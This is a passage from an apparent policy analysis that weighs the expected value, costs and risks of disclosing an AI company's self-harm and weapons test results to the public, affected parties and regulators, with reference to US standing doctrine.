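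Uncertainty also raises the average. If all three probabilities of the catastrophe seem equally likely, the average value is $1.11 million, nearly four times the middle estimate. About 90% of that comes from the highest guess. Supporters of early disclosure can fairly say that ignorance is no reason to assume the middle figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the result depends almost entirely on a made-up number.

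The calculation leaves out the cost of disclosure. If disclosure is worth $300,000, handing over existing test results would easily be worthwhile. A new independent audit might not be, since even the cheapest kind that Brundage and colleagues describe would probably cost at least that much.

It also leaves out the harm that disclosure can do. If publishing a model's weapons tests raised the probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.013%, the expected loss would rise by $300,000, cancelling the whole benefit. Giving the tests only to a competent regulator could avoid most of that loss.

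The chances of 0.6 and 0.5 probably also differ between the two risks. A subscriber who learns that a chatbot responds badly to suicidal users can stop using it, but can't avoid a pandemic that way. Revealing a weapons risk averts harm only if the company or an official acts on it. The company might also have fixed either fault without telling anyone, in which case the formula overstates the benefit of disclosure. The formula also puts a price on deaths, which many people will reject, and counts a loss the same whoever suffers it.

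### What Model B's risks would justify

The two risks justify disclosing different things to different people. The company has Model A's history, a comparison of the two models and conversations that are fairly safe to show. That supports a right for the public to see the self-harm scores before release, and for people with a claim over Model A to see more. If the snapshots of Model B failed the tests badly, a rule like section 8(e) would go further and require the company to tell a regulator within 30 days, which in this case would be before the launch. No US AI law requires that, because the state laws require risk reports only for catastrophes.

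Evidence about weapons should go to officials who can keep it secret and order more tests. A theoretical danger is enough to justify routine reports from every large developer, because the reports take little work to produce and may provide the first real evidence. It isn't enough to let any worried person demand particular records from one company. Under *Clapper* and *TransUnion*, US federal courts wouldn't accept such a demand without an imminent injury. The charity could reasonably expect to read the self-harm scores and to learn that the company had tested whether Model B helps with weapons, but it would have to rely on a regulator to read the weapons results.
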